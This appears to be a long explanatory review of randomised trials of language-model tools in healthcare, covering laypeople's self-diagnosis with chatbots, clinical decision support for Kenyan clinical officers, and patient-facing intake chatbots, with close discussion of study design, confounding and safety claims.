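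Participants also had trouble choosing among the chatbots' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' lists. Participants included an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of these were on the lists. Random picks from the chatbots' suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so participants' judgement improved the selection very little.

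Some participants seem to have judged the advice by its tone. One explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Several asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be. Others used the chatbot well. One withheld a symptom and later used it to test the model's suggestions. Another, whose scenario was a kidney stone, corrected Llama 3 when it misinterpreted the symptoms, and reached the right answer.

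### Could a cheaper test have predicted this?

A trial with 1,298 people is slower and more expensive than running a benchmark, so a benchmark that gave the same result would be useful. Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper tests matched the trial, in analyses they added after registering it.

For the first check, they took 236 questions from MedQA, the examination-style benchmark, that mentioned conditions relevant to the ten scenarios. They then compared each model's score on the questions for a scenario with the results of people who had used the model for that scenario. The models' MedQA scores were higher than people's scores on conditions in all 30 combinations of model and scenario, and higher than their scores on disposition in 26. The two sets of scores were largely unrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users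 got the scenario right.

For the second check, they replaced the participants with GPT-4o. They gave it a scenario and told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge. It consulted one of the three models, then answered the same two questions. Across 300 conversations, the simulated patients chose the right disposition 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the real participants' rates.

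The simulated patients were also poor at showing which scenarios people would find hard, so developers could not correct for the simulation's optimism by subtracting a constant amount. On disposition, when the simulated patients scored 10 points higher on a scenario, real GPT-4o users scored only about 3 points higher, and the relationship was no stronger for the other two models. On conditions, there was no relationship. The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right disposition or all ten chose a wrong one, so running the simulation ten times added little information beyond running it once.

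In these analyses, each model provides only ten scenarios to compare, and some of the MedQA scores rest on very few questions (six for tinnitus), so chance could hide a moderate relationship. The analyses also test only whether a model's users do better on the topics where the model itself scores better. Three models of the same generation can't show whether people do better with a stronger model. The results are a good reason not to use a benchmark or a simulated patient in place of real users, but they are not evidence that better models won't help people.

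### How much do the trial's weaknesses matter?

Ethan Goh, who led the 2024 trial of GPT-4 with doctors, told the *New York Times* that people asking about made-up scenarios may behave differently from people asking about their own health. Somebody with real gallstones knows where it hurts without checking the scenario, and has more reason to keep asking questions than a volunteer paid £2.25. But the scenarios described the symptoms clearly, including some that a real patient might not have noticed or thought worth mentioning. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that real patients may also be frightened or in pain. It isn't clear whether real patients would do better or worse overall.

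Boredom can't easily explain why the control arm did better at identifying conditions, because its members had the same scenarios and pay as the chatbot users. It might explain part of the difference if using a chatbot takes more effort, since a user has to type out the history while a searcher can type three words and read. Boredom could also hide a real benefit on disposition, because people who give little attention to any source will choose much the same care whichever one they have.

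The scoring may also have favoured the control arm. It did not penalise wrong guesses, so people who listed more conditions had a better chance of a match. Someone could copy a long list from a web page on the causes of headaches without understanding much. This objection does not apply to the disposition scores, because participants had to choose one answer.

Letting the control arm search the web was a fair comparison, because that is what most people would do without a chatbot. But the finding depends on what people can find by searching, and British adults have a free, well-written NHS website. People who lack a good source in their own language might gain more from a chatbot, but the trial can't show whether they would. Outside a trial, people can also use both, by asking a chatbot and then checking the NHS website.

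### Other trials with written cases

Few researchers have studied laypeople using language models. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, a systematic review of how accurately people and software judge the urgency of symptoms, found four studies of language models. Patients did not enter their own symptoms in any of the four.

*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller trial, run in Germany in March 2024. Each of the 600 participants, who had no medical training, received one of 27 cases based on descriptions that patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor and treating the problem themselves. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom checker that asks structured questions, and chose again.

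| Share choosing the right level of care | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Before Ada | After Ada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 54.8% | 54.2% | 53.2% | 64.5% |
| Emergencies | 68.2% | 90.9% | 63.6% | 81.8% |
| Cases that needed a doctor, but not urgently | 83.8% | 85.7% | 82.8% | 83.4% |
| Cases suitable for self-care | 16.3% | 8.1% | 13.1% | 36.9% |

ChatGPT's advice made no difference overall, while Ada's raised accuracy by 11 points. The researchers entered the cases themselves and showed participants only the results, so incomplete messages can't explain why ChatGPT's advice didn't help. The advice seems to have been too cautious. Of the people who saw it, 13% moved to a more urgent level of care and 4% to a less urgent one. Even fewer people than before recognised the cases they could treat at home.

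Ada helped mostly with the self-care cases, so its main benefit was fewer unnecessary visits to a doctor. The improvement on emergencies looks large for both tools and would matter most for safety, but neither change was statistically significant, and the percentages imply only about 22 answers in each arm. A trial with many more emergencies might have found that ChatGPT made people safer but led to more unnecessary appointments. ChatGPT's overall accuracy score would not have shown this, because the two effects cancel out.

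In the German trial, too, people often didn't take good advice. Of the 170 participants who had chosen wrongly and then saw correct advice from Ada, only 63 changed to the right answer. Similarly, 22 of the 36 who had chosen correctly kept their answer after seeing wrong advice from ChatGPT. In separate interviews with 24 people who had used the tools themselves, some said they ignored replies that seemed generic, and others felt so overwhelmed by the list of possible diagnoses that they decided to see a doctor quickly.

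A much larger trial finished in China in July 2025 but does not seem to have published results. According to the trial directory Syfrah, the study compared the Chinese model DeepSeek with an ordinary search engine on 48 written cases, 12 for each of four levels of urgency. Participants gave a diagnosis and a level of care before and after using their assigned tool. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, another copy of the registry record, lists 6,360 participants, enough to detect effects that the Oxford trial would have missed.

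Its results will need careful reading when they appear. The researchers submitted the trial to the register more than four months after the last participant had finished, so readers can't be sure that they chose the outcomes in advance. They also excluded anyone who finished in under three minutes in the search arm or under six minutes in the DeepSeek arm. There is some reason for the difference, since a conversation takes longer than a search. But if careless people tend to finish quickly, the stricter limit may have removed more of them from the DeepSeek arm, which would make DeepSeek look better than it is.

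### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

The models in the Oxford trial are now more than two generations old. One of the researchers acknowledges in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that a common response to such studies is that AI moves faster than academic publishing. Adam Mahdi, the senior researcher on the trial, told Science News that the models' medical knowledge was already so extensive that it would be difficult to improve, and that "the problem was interaction with people".

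This is a good reply for identifying conditions, where the models alone scored 95%. It is much weaker for disposition, where they scored only 56% even when given the whole case. A model that was right about where to go for care 85% of the time could help people considerably, even if they still gave it too little information and ignored some of its advice.

OpenAI replied that it had retired the model used in the trial and that its current models are much better at health questions. A spokesperson also told the *New York Times* that current ChatGPT models are roughly six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. This is the right kind of improvement, but the ratio means little without the starting rate, since a rise from 2% of replies to 12% would also be sixfold. More usefully, the retest by Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that 37% of free-text answers included a question.

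Two Google studies tested whether such questions help. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, built a chatbot that asks for more context before it settles on an answer. They had 130 people discuss their own health questions with it and with ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order and without knowing which was which. Participants rated the chatbot that asked questions as more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to their situation. In earlier interviews, people had valued the questions even when they had to wait several turns for an answer. The study measured only what people thought of the chatbots, so it can't show whether they would have made better decisions.

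*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy of a chatbot's diagnoses. Through the Fitbit app, 13,917 people described their own symptoms to one of five randomly assigned versions of a Gemini-based chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most general chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user, either with the standard questions that medical students learn or with questions the model chose itself. The researchers counted a diagnosis as right if the chatbot's top five included the condition a clinician had diagnosed.

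The four versions that interviewed users were about 28% more accurate on average than the one that let users lead. Accuracy did not differ significantly between questions from medical training (78%) and questions from the model (72%). In a separate comparison, the chatbot was also more accurate than clinicians who read the same conversations, although the clinicians could not ask their own questions.

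Only 1,228 of the participants reported a diagnosis from a clinician, and people who see a doctor and then answer a survey may differ from the rest. This is still good evidence that a chatbot can recover much of the information users leave out, and the participants had real symptoms. But Breda and colleagues measured the chatbot's diagnosis, not what the person decided to do, and their study had no arm without AI. They attribute the fall in the Oxford trial largely to incomplete or misrepresented information from users. But according to the trial's figures, more than half of the loss came later, when participants left out a relevant condition that the chatbot had mentioned.

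In the Oxford trial, about half of the conversations that mentioned a relevant condition ended with the participant naming one. If better interviewing raised the share of conversations that mention one from 69% to 95%, and people still used half of the correct suggestions, they would name a relevant condition roughly 48% of the time, close to what the control arm achieved by searching the web. To do much better than a web search, a chatbot would also have to present its conclusions in a way that people understand and act on. Newer models may do this, perhaps by giving one clear recommendation instead of a list, but none of these studies tested it.

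*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) proposes checking whether a model asks the key questions first, corrects unsafe plans and judges urgency sensibly when facts are missing. Such checks would catch a chatbot that never asks how a headache began, but they can't measure what the user does with the answer.

People disagree about whether to change the chatbots or teach the users. Flashman (2026), in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, asks whether the NHS should help patients use commercial chatbots more safely, since they will use them anyway. Andrew Bean, who led the Oxford trial, told the *New York Times* that users shouldn't necessarily have to write the perfect question. The American Academy of Family Physicians' blog post *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026) likewise calls for chatbots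 to get much better at asking for information that patients don't know is relevant. Changing the chatbot seems more promising, because one update reaches every user, including those who would never attend a class or are too ill to remember what they learned. But nobody has compared the two approaches in a trial.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Oxford trial with models from 2025 or 2026. Chatbots have probably become better at getting the facts from users, and the best ones have more medical knowledge, but it is still unknown whether people now choose better care with them than without them. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that the Oxford team plans similar studies in other countries and languages, and over time. A repeat will be harder to interpret than the original, because a control group told to use its normal sources would now get much of its advice from a language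 model too. In 2024, few searches returned an AI-written summary above the links, so the control group mostly read ordinary web pages.

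## Did patients do better when their clinicians had a language model?

Most of the evidence comes from Penda Health, a private company that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of the care there is provided by clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. They treat everything from colds to chest pain, often with no senior colleague to ask. In 2024, Penda built a language model into the software the officers use to write their notes. Two studies have since compared officers with and without the model. Those with it wrote better notes and seemed to make fewer mistakes, but neither study showed that their patients did better.

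### Fewer errors on paper

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, AI Consult, which runs OpenAI's GPT-4o in the background of each visit. When an officer finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the list of drugs, the model checks it and returns a colour. Green means no concern, and yellow offers advice that the officer can open or ignore. Red brings up a warning that the officer has to acknowledge before going on, but the officer still makes every decision.

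Penda ran the study as a quality-improvement project between January and April 2025, but it chose by chance which half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics would have the tool. In that respect the study was a cluster-randomised trial. It covered 106 clinicians and 39,849 visits by the headline count, although the two groups add up to 39,579. To measure errors, 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing that the study concerned an AI tool. These were the results for the main study period, from March onwards:

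| Kind of error | Relative reduction with the tool (95% interval) | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 32% (22 to 41) | 11 |
| Choosing tests | 10% (1 to 19) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7 to 24) | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% (7 to 18) | 14 |

These figures imply that the physicians found a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it. For treatment errors, the rates were about 57% without the tool and 49% with it.

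Two physicians who read the same notes often disagreed about whether the notes contained an error. Their agreement scored between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement of this kind usually makes a real difference harder to detect rather than creating a false one, so it doesn't explain the result.

A more serious problem is that the physicians saw only the notes. AI Consult led clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study their typical note was 600 characters long, compared with 490 without the tool. If an officer asked about allergies but didn't write down the answer, the physicians couldn't tell that the question had been asked. Some of the reduction in errors, especially in history-taking, may therefore reflect better record-keeping. This is a less convincing explanation for the fall in wrong prescriptions. When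 Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the notes, its grades showed a larger fall in treatment errors than the physicians' did (22% against 13%). That may be because clinicians with the tool had revised their notes until another OpenAI model no longer flagged problems.

OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physicians who graded the notes, and took part in the analysis and the writing.

Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit, but only about 39% answered. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be chance. Whether patients went elsewhere for care is also a poor guide to whether their treatment was right. Patients prescribed an inappropriate drug were less likely to go elsewhere than those prescribed only appropriate drugs (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they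 came for.

Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, seven in the AI group and five in the group without the tool, and one patient died in each group. The patient who died in the group without the tool was a young adult with chest pain. The model was running silently for comparison and had raised several red alerts that the clinician could not see. In the AI group, an infant with low oxygen levels died after the model advised giving oxygen. This was early in the rollout, when red alerts did not appear reliably, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. The reviewers found no case in which the model's advice created a new danger.

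The tool did little until Penda actively encouraged clinicians to use it. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4% (−3 to 11), and clinicians left red alerts unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about as often as colleagues who couldn't see them. Penda then appointed a champion in each clinic, coached individual clinicians and told them how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group but stayed near 40% in the other group. The reductions in the table therefore reflect the combined effect of the software and the management campaign. Visits also became longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0.

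### The randomised trial

Penda's next study measured what happened to patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025. The tool used a May 2025 release of GPT-4o and the same three colours. The trial offered officers no incentive to follow the tool's advice.

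The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and safety events ranging from a wrong prescription to death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two Kenyan family physicians then independently judged each reported event from summaries that didn't show whether the officer had the tool. The patients and research assistants didn't know either. This is a strong design for a trial in working clinics, although the outcome combines minor problems, such as a lingering cough, with deaths.

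Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. These raw counts give slightly higher odds of failure with the tool (odds ratio about 1.08). The main analysis, which allowed for differences between clinics and between officers, gave lower odds with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). That is about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more.

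The two figures can show opposite effects because the arms had different proportions of their patients at each clinic. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at Zimmerman whoever the officer is, perhaps because its patients are sicker, having more patients there raises the AI arm's overall failure rate.

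An invented example with two clinics shows how far this can go. Suppose that the tool prevents a quarter of failures in both.

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B, with healthier patients | 9 of 1,000 (0.9%) | 36 of 3,000 (1.2%) |
| Both clinics together | 99 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

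The tool helps patients in each clinic but appears to harm them when the clinics' results are pooled. Comparing patients within the same clinic recovers the true effect. With only 103 officers in 16 clinics, random assignment could easily leave the two groups unevenly spread across the clinics. Penda's earlier study had reduced this problem by dividing the clinicians within each clinic between the two groups.

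The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it is still uncertain. The trial recorded 196 failures, or about 12 per clinic, which is too few to say precisely how the clinics differ. Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because their statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That is a fair reading of the odds ratio, but listeners would probably not realise that the arm with the tool had more failures.

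### What changed in the clinics

The same panel of six physicians rated the notes of 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. The software let officers copy the model's suggestions straight into the record, so these ratings partly measure how well GPT-4o writes.

Prescribing changed much less. Among patients with a fever of at least 38°C, 76% received antibiotics in the AI arm and 79% in the control arm. Agweyu and colleagues found no significant difference in how often officers used antibiotics correctly (odds ratio 0.86, 0.48 to 1.55) or prescribed antimalarials wrongly (0.76, 0.17 to 3.43). These intervals are wide enough to include a substantial improvement or decline. The tool also made no clear difference to the diagnosis of high blood pressure or of malnutrition in children.

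One difference favoured the control arm. Officers who had the tool classed 50% of the patients they assessed as at risk of type 2 diabetes, compared with 54% in the control arm. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the model had identified some patients as already diabetic rather than at risk. The difference may also be due to chance, since they tested many secondary outcomes without correcting for the number of tests.

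Spending on antibiotics fell by $0.15 per patient (0.04 to 0.25), while the model cost about $0.04 per patient to run. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* attributes the saving to the choice of cheaper drugs. The researchers made this comparison only after the trial, and the $0.04 excludes the cost of building and maintaining the software.

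The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It judged the model's advice unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42 of them (4.2%), and clearly so in 11. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the officer's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

That last figure is much higher than the share of alerts that officers ignored. Even if officers never had a good reason to ignore an alert, they had followed some or all of the advice in at least 484 of the 716 unjustified responses. The most common failing seems to have been following only part of the advice. For example, an officer might order the recommended malaria test but still prescribe an antibiotic that the model had advised against. Some of these officers may have had good reasons that they didn't write down. But if the panel was right in even half of these cases,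 better use of the same advice could have improved care considerably.

An audit of red alerts can't find the model's omissions, in which it should have raised an alert and showed a green tick instead.

### Do officers follow bad advice more readily than good?

The evidence was more worrying for an earlier version of AI Consult, in which officers had to click a button to get the model's opinion. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which officers had clicked the button. The model gave potentially harmful advice in 115 of these visits (7.8%), most often about drugs, and officers adopted at least part of it in 67 (58%). Where the officer's own notes contained a risk to the patient, the model's advice led the officer to remove or reduce that risk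 in 118 visits, which the researchers put at 22% of the opportunities. They concluded that officers were much more likely to act on harmful guidance than on helpful guidance.

The comparison may exaggerate the difference. When the researchers audited the 37 most serious cases, they found that most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that the officer had already written down. Officers could follow that kind of advice by leaving their plan unchanged, but they had to change the plan to follow helpful advice. In 62% of visits, they changed nothing in response to the model. This general tendency could therefore produce much of the gap between 58% and 22%, even if officers were no more inclined to accept bad advice than good. The size of the effect is unknown because the audit did not cover the 78 less serious cases. Even if it is large, false reassurance from the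 model is still a danger to patients.

The physicians also found safety concerns in 37% of the officers' notes before the model replied. In 9% of all the notes, the possible harm was severe or life-threatening. These figures make the 7.8% look less alarming, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients were safer overall. Follow-up reviews found no patients injured by the harmful advice.

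### Was the assistance safe?

Agweyu and colleagues go too far when they write in the abstract of the trial report that the model's assistance "was safe". In the discussion, they rightly warn that the lack of a difference between the arms "should not be interpreted as evidence of safety equivalence".

The trial recorded 33 serious adverse events: 27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths. Among the patients in the analysis, 14 in the AI arm and 17 in the control arm died or were admitted to hospital. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 1.94), so the data are consistent with anything from a 70% reduction in the odds of these events to a near doubling. The trial also can't establish non-inferiority, because the researchers set no margin in advance.

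The other evidence for safety in the abstract is that independent reviewers judged none of these events to be related to the tool. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because when a tool only gives advice, its contribution to a harm is rarely obvious. If a green tick reassures an officer about a plan that was already wrong, a reviewer will naturally attribute the harm to the plan rather than the tool.

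The trial also excluded patients who needed immediate stabilisation or referral when they arrived, for whom a wrong decision is most dangerous. Even a much larger trial with the same exclusion would provide little evidence about emergencies.

The public statements were mostly closer to the abstract than to the discussion. In the University of Birmingham announcement, Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, said that AI "can be integrated safely into real clinical workflows". Bilal Mateen, the senior author, was a little more careful, saying that the technology "appears safe". The trial supports the narrower claim that researchers looked for harm in the usual ways and saw no sign of it.

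### Exclusions, mistakes and interests

The main analysis included 9,347 of the 10,591 eligible patients who consented. Agweyu and colleagues' flow diagram shows why the others were excluded. The largest group was 570 patients whose officers had not agreed to take part. Another 306 saw officers from both arms, and 254 saw more than one officer from the same arm.

Excluding those 254 is odd, because both of their officers had the same assignment and the patient's arm was never in doubt. The methods section also describes an intention-to-treat analysis that keeps visits handled by an officer from the wrong arm, which seems inconsistent with dropping the 306. Visits passed between officers may include more of the difficult cases, so excluding them could hide failures. But the 254 divided almost evenly between the arms, 130 with the tool and 124 without, which makes a large bias unlikely.

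The researchers lost touch with 61 patients in the AI arm and 29 in the control arm. These are tiny shares of the total, but the raw counts of treatment failure differed by only eight. If patients were unreachable because they had become seriously ill, a few uncounted failures could change the comparison.

A software error also gave some control officers access to AI Consult. Staff corrected it quickly, and it accounted for 45 protocol violations, or 0.4% of encounters, which is too few to matter. The officers' earlier experience with the tool could matter much more. The trial began enrolling on 22 April 2025, four days after Penda's previous study ended. By then 57 clinicians had used AI Consult for up to 11 weeks and had learned from it, as the share of their visits in which the model's first response was red had fallen from 45% to 35%. Since the trial assigned officers afresh in the same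 network, some of these clinicians probably ended up in the control arm. If they kept their new habits, the trial underestimated the tool's effect on clinicians who have never used one, because some of the control officers had already learned from it.

The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice while Penda developed AI Consult. The researchers declared that Penda had chosen OpenAI's model before OpenAI offered this help, and that OpenAI had no part in designing, analysing or reporting the trial. Two researchers, Robert Korom and Sarah Kiptinness, hold stock options in Penda. However, the physicians who judged the outcomes did not know which patients' officers had the tool. The trial was considerably more independent of OpenAI than the 2025 study. The researchers also published the full system prompt and the model's settings, which most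 trials in this field do not.

### Why better notes might not mean healthier patients

Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does. In the 2025 study, physicians found a treatment error in about half of all visits, yet only around 4% of the patients who answered the phone were not feeling better. Denniston says of the trial that many patients have conditions that clear up by themselves, so even much better reasoning may barely change the results.

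A rough calculation suggests that the effect should be small. In the 2025 study, AI Consult cut treatment errors by 13%. If it did the same in the trial, and every treatment failure came from such an error, failures would fall from 20 per 1,000 patients to a little over 17, provided the tool prevented harmful errors as often as harmless ones. Some failures have nothing to do with errors, so the fall should be smaller still. The trial's best estimate was a larger fall, of 5 per 1,000. The tool may be especially good at preventing harmful errors, but chance seems a more likely explanation because the interval is so wide.

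Fourteen days may also be too short to show the harm from a missed diagnosis. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but AI Consult prompted her to check his heart because his pulse was fast, and she heard a murmur. A specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. If Njeri had sent the boy home and his cold had cleared up, the trial's primary outcome would probably have counted the visit as a success.

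The officers may also have used the tool less than their colleagues did in the 2025 study a few weeks earlier. That study included coaching and rankings, and visits with the tool took over three minutes longer than visits without it. In the trial, the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both arms. If reading and acting on advice takes time, officers who spent no extra time may have acted on less of it.

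The clinicians' decisions may have improved less than their notes did. Both Penda studies measured the quality of care mainly by asking physicians to read records. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested that method at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after receiving a language model's comments. A physician at the clinic examined and treated the same patient, and judged the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. Academic physicians elsewhere judged some of the plans from the notes alone.

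The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. The academic physicians preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. With the model's help, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more tests for urinary infections and anaemia that did. They did not detect significantly more of the conditions.

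This study can't show whether the model helped or harmed patients, because a physician treated all of them. But it is strong evidence that a plan can look better to someone reading the notes without suiting the patient better. The Kenyan results may partly reflect this, since the ratings of the notes improved clearly while the prescriptions hardly changed. However, the clinics, health workers and software were different, and nobody has had physicians examine Penda's patients in the same way.

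### Trials in hospitals

Hospital patients are sicker, so better decisions are more likely to change their outcomes. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and colleagues, 2026) reports a cluster-randomised trial with 66 emergency physicians at two hospitals in San Diego. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and American hospitals must report how well they follow a complex set of rules for treating it. A small language model from Meta read each patient's record at discharge and checked whether the physician had followed the rules. Human experts reviewed the model's assessments, and physicians in the intervention arm then received an email about the case. Control physicians were told about a case only if it was in the small official sample, usually three or four months later.

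Physicians who received the prompt feedback followed the rules in 82.9% of cases, compared with 70.1% for the others, an adjusted difference of 13.0 percentage points (2.5 to 23.4). The trial found no significant difference in admissions to intensive care or in deaths within 30 days, but with 301 patients it had little chance of finding one.

Much of the improvement concerned a rule about giving a large volume of fluid. Physicians can satisfy this rule by giving the fluid or by recording a good reason for giving less, and Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that better records may explain part of the gain. They also cite a review that found no good evidence that following the whole set of rules improves survival. As in Kenya, the model clearly improved the measured process, but it remains uncertain whether that process benefits patients. However, this trial tested feedback after the event,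 which is quite different from advice during a visit.

Decision-support software that was not a language model has reduced deaths in a randomised trial. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes the trial, in which the software read the electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) of 15,965 hospital patients. In the intervention arm, it warned the physician when it predicted a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in that arm had died, compared with 4.3% in the control arm. Most of the benefit was among patients the software had classed as high-risk, whose death rate fell by about 31% (10 to 47).

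This result probably differs from Kenya's because the patients and the software's task were different, not because one kind of AI works and the other doesn't. About one in 25 of these hospital patients died within three months, whereas the Kenyan trial recorded 6 deaths among more than 9,000 patients. The electrocardiogram software also gave physicians information they could not easily have found themselves, and identified a small group in serious danger. AI Consult mostly checked an officer's own notes for gaps, in patients who were usually going to recover. A language model might do more good, but also more harm, where patients are in greater danger.

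MetroWest Artificial Intelligence Research Workgroup's *Prospective Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Artificial Intelligence Model in Critical Care Outcomes* is a randomised trial of language-model advice in intensive care. It has a target of 1,000 patients, and its registry entry lists it as not yet recruiting. The trial will record clinical outcomes, but its primary outcome is a composite of medical errors.

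## What have trials of chatbots that talk to patients shown?

In the Kenyan studies, only the clinicians used the language model, but in other trials patients have described their problems to a chatbot themselves. These trials show that most patients who try a chatbot like it, and that it can save a doctor time. One trial found that people's symptoms of depression improved. But none of the trials shows whether patients who use a chatbot come to more or less harm than patients who get ordinary care.

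### Chatbots before a hospital appointment

One of the earliest large trials put a chatbot at a hospital reception desk. Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Outpatient reception via collaboration between nurses and a large language model*, randomly assigned 2,164 people at a Chinese hospital to a nurse working with a chatbot or a nurse alone. Patients rated their satisfaction 3.91 out of 5 on average with the nurse and chatbot, compared with 3.39 with a nurse alone. The primary outcome was satisfaction, which is weak evidence of whether patients got the right advice.

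*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that took on more of a doctor's work. Many Chinese patients see a hospital specialist without first seeing a primary care doctor. The specialist then has no referral letter, and has only a few minutes to find out what is wrong. The chatbot, PreA, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Patients spoke or typed to it on a phone for about three and a half minutes. It then produced one to three possible diagnoses, with the evidence for and against each, and a report that also suggested tests and treatment. The specialist read this report on the patient's phone, to prevent copying into the notes.

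The researchers froze PreA before the trial and recruited people from the waiting rooms of two hospitals in western China between February and April 2025. They analysed 2,069 participants, about a fifth of whom were relatives or carers answering for a patient. One arm used PreA alone, another used it with help from a medical assistant, and the control arm went straight to the specialist. The trial had three primary outcomes:

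| Primary outcome | PreA alone | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
| Specialist's rating of how much the report helped (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 1.73 |
| Patient's rating of how easy it was to communicate (1 to 5) | 3.99 | 3.44 |

Consultations were 28.7% shorter with PreA (95% confidence interval 22.7 to 34.8), or about 76 seconds. Specialists spent about 11 seconds longer reading the report beforehand, so the net saving was just over a minute per patient. Tao and colleagues also found that specialists in the trial saw 28.5 patients per shift, while similar specialists outside it saw 24.8. This comparison is weaker because specialists were not randomly assigned to take part, and those who joined may have been faster already.

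The arm with an assistant had almost the same results as the arm without one. Tao and colleagues take this as confirmation that PreA can operate autonomously. But the help they describe was mainly technical, such as explaining that the screen worked like the messaging app WeChat. The result therefore shows that patients could manage the software by themselves, but not that PreA would be safe without medical supervision, because every patient saw a specialist soon afterwards.

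### How much do the ratings prove?

Basu (2026), in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, calls the PreA trial one of the more rigorous of its kind but doubts two of its three primary outcomes. Patients knew whether they had used PreA. Specialists weren't told, but they could easily distinguish a PreA report from the control report. The control report gave only the patient's age and sex, so almost any medical history would have looked more useful.

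Basu accepts that the control report represents usual care at these hospitals, which makes it a fair comparison for a hospital deciding whether to buy PreA. But the comparison can't show that the benefit required a language model. Nobody tested a printed form with ten questions, which might have received much of the same rating from specialists.

Basu also objects to the researchers describing the change in the specialists' ratings as a 113% increase. The percentage depends on where the scale starts. If the five answers had been numbered from 0 to 4, the averages would have been 0.73 and 2.69, and the same change would have been a 268% increase. Saying that the average rating rose by about two points is clearer.

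The patients' rating rose by about half a point, or 0.7 standard deviations. In the review described earlier, lack of blinding exaggerated patient-reported effects by 0.56 standard deviations on average, so patients' expectations could account for most of this gain.

Tao and colleagues acknowledge the problem but give three reasons not to worry much about it: the ratings are consistent with the recorded consultation times, doctors' notes did not differ between the arms, and the control consultations were about as long as usual. The third reason is helpful because it suggests that specialists were not dragging out the control visits. The first is less convincing, because shorter consultations don't show that patients really found it easier to talk.

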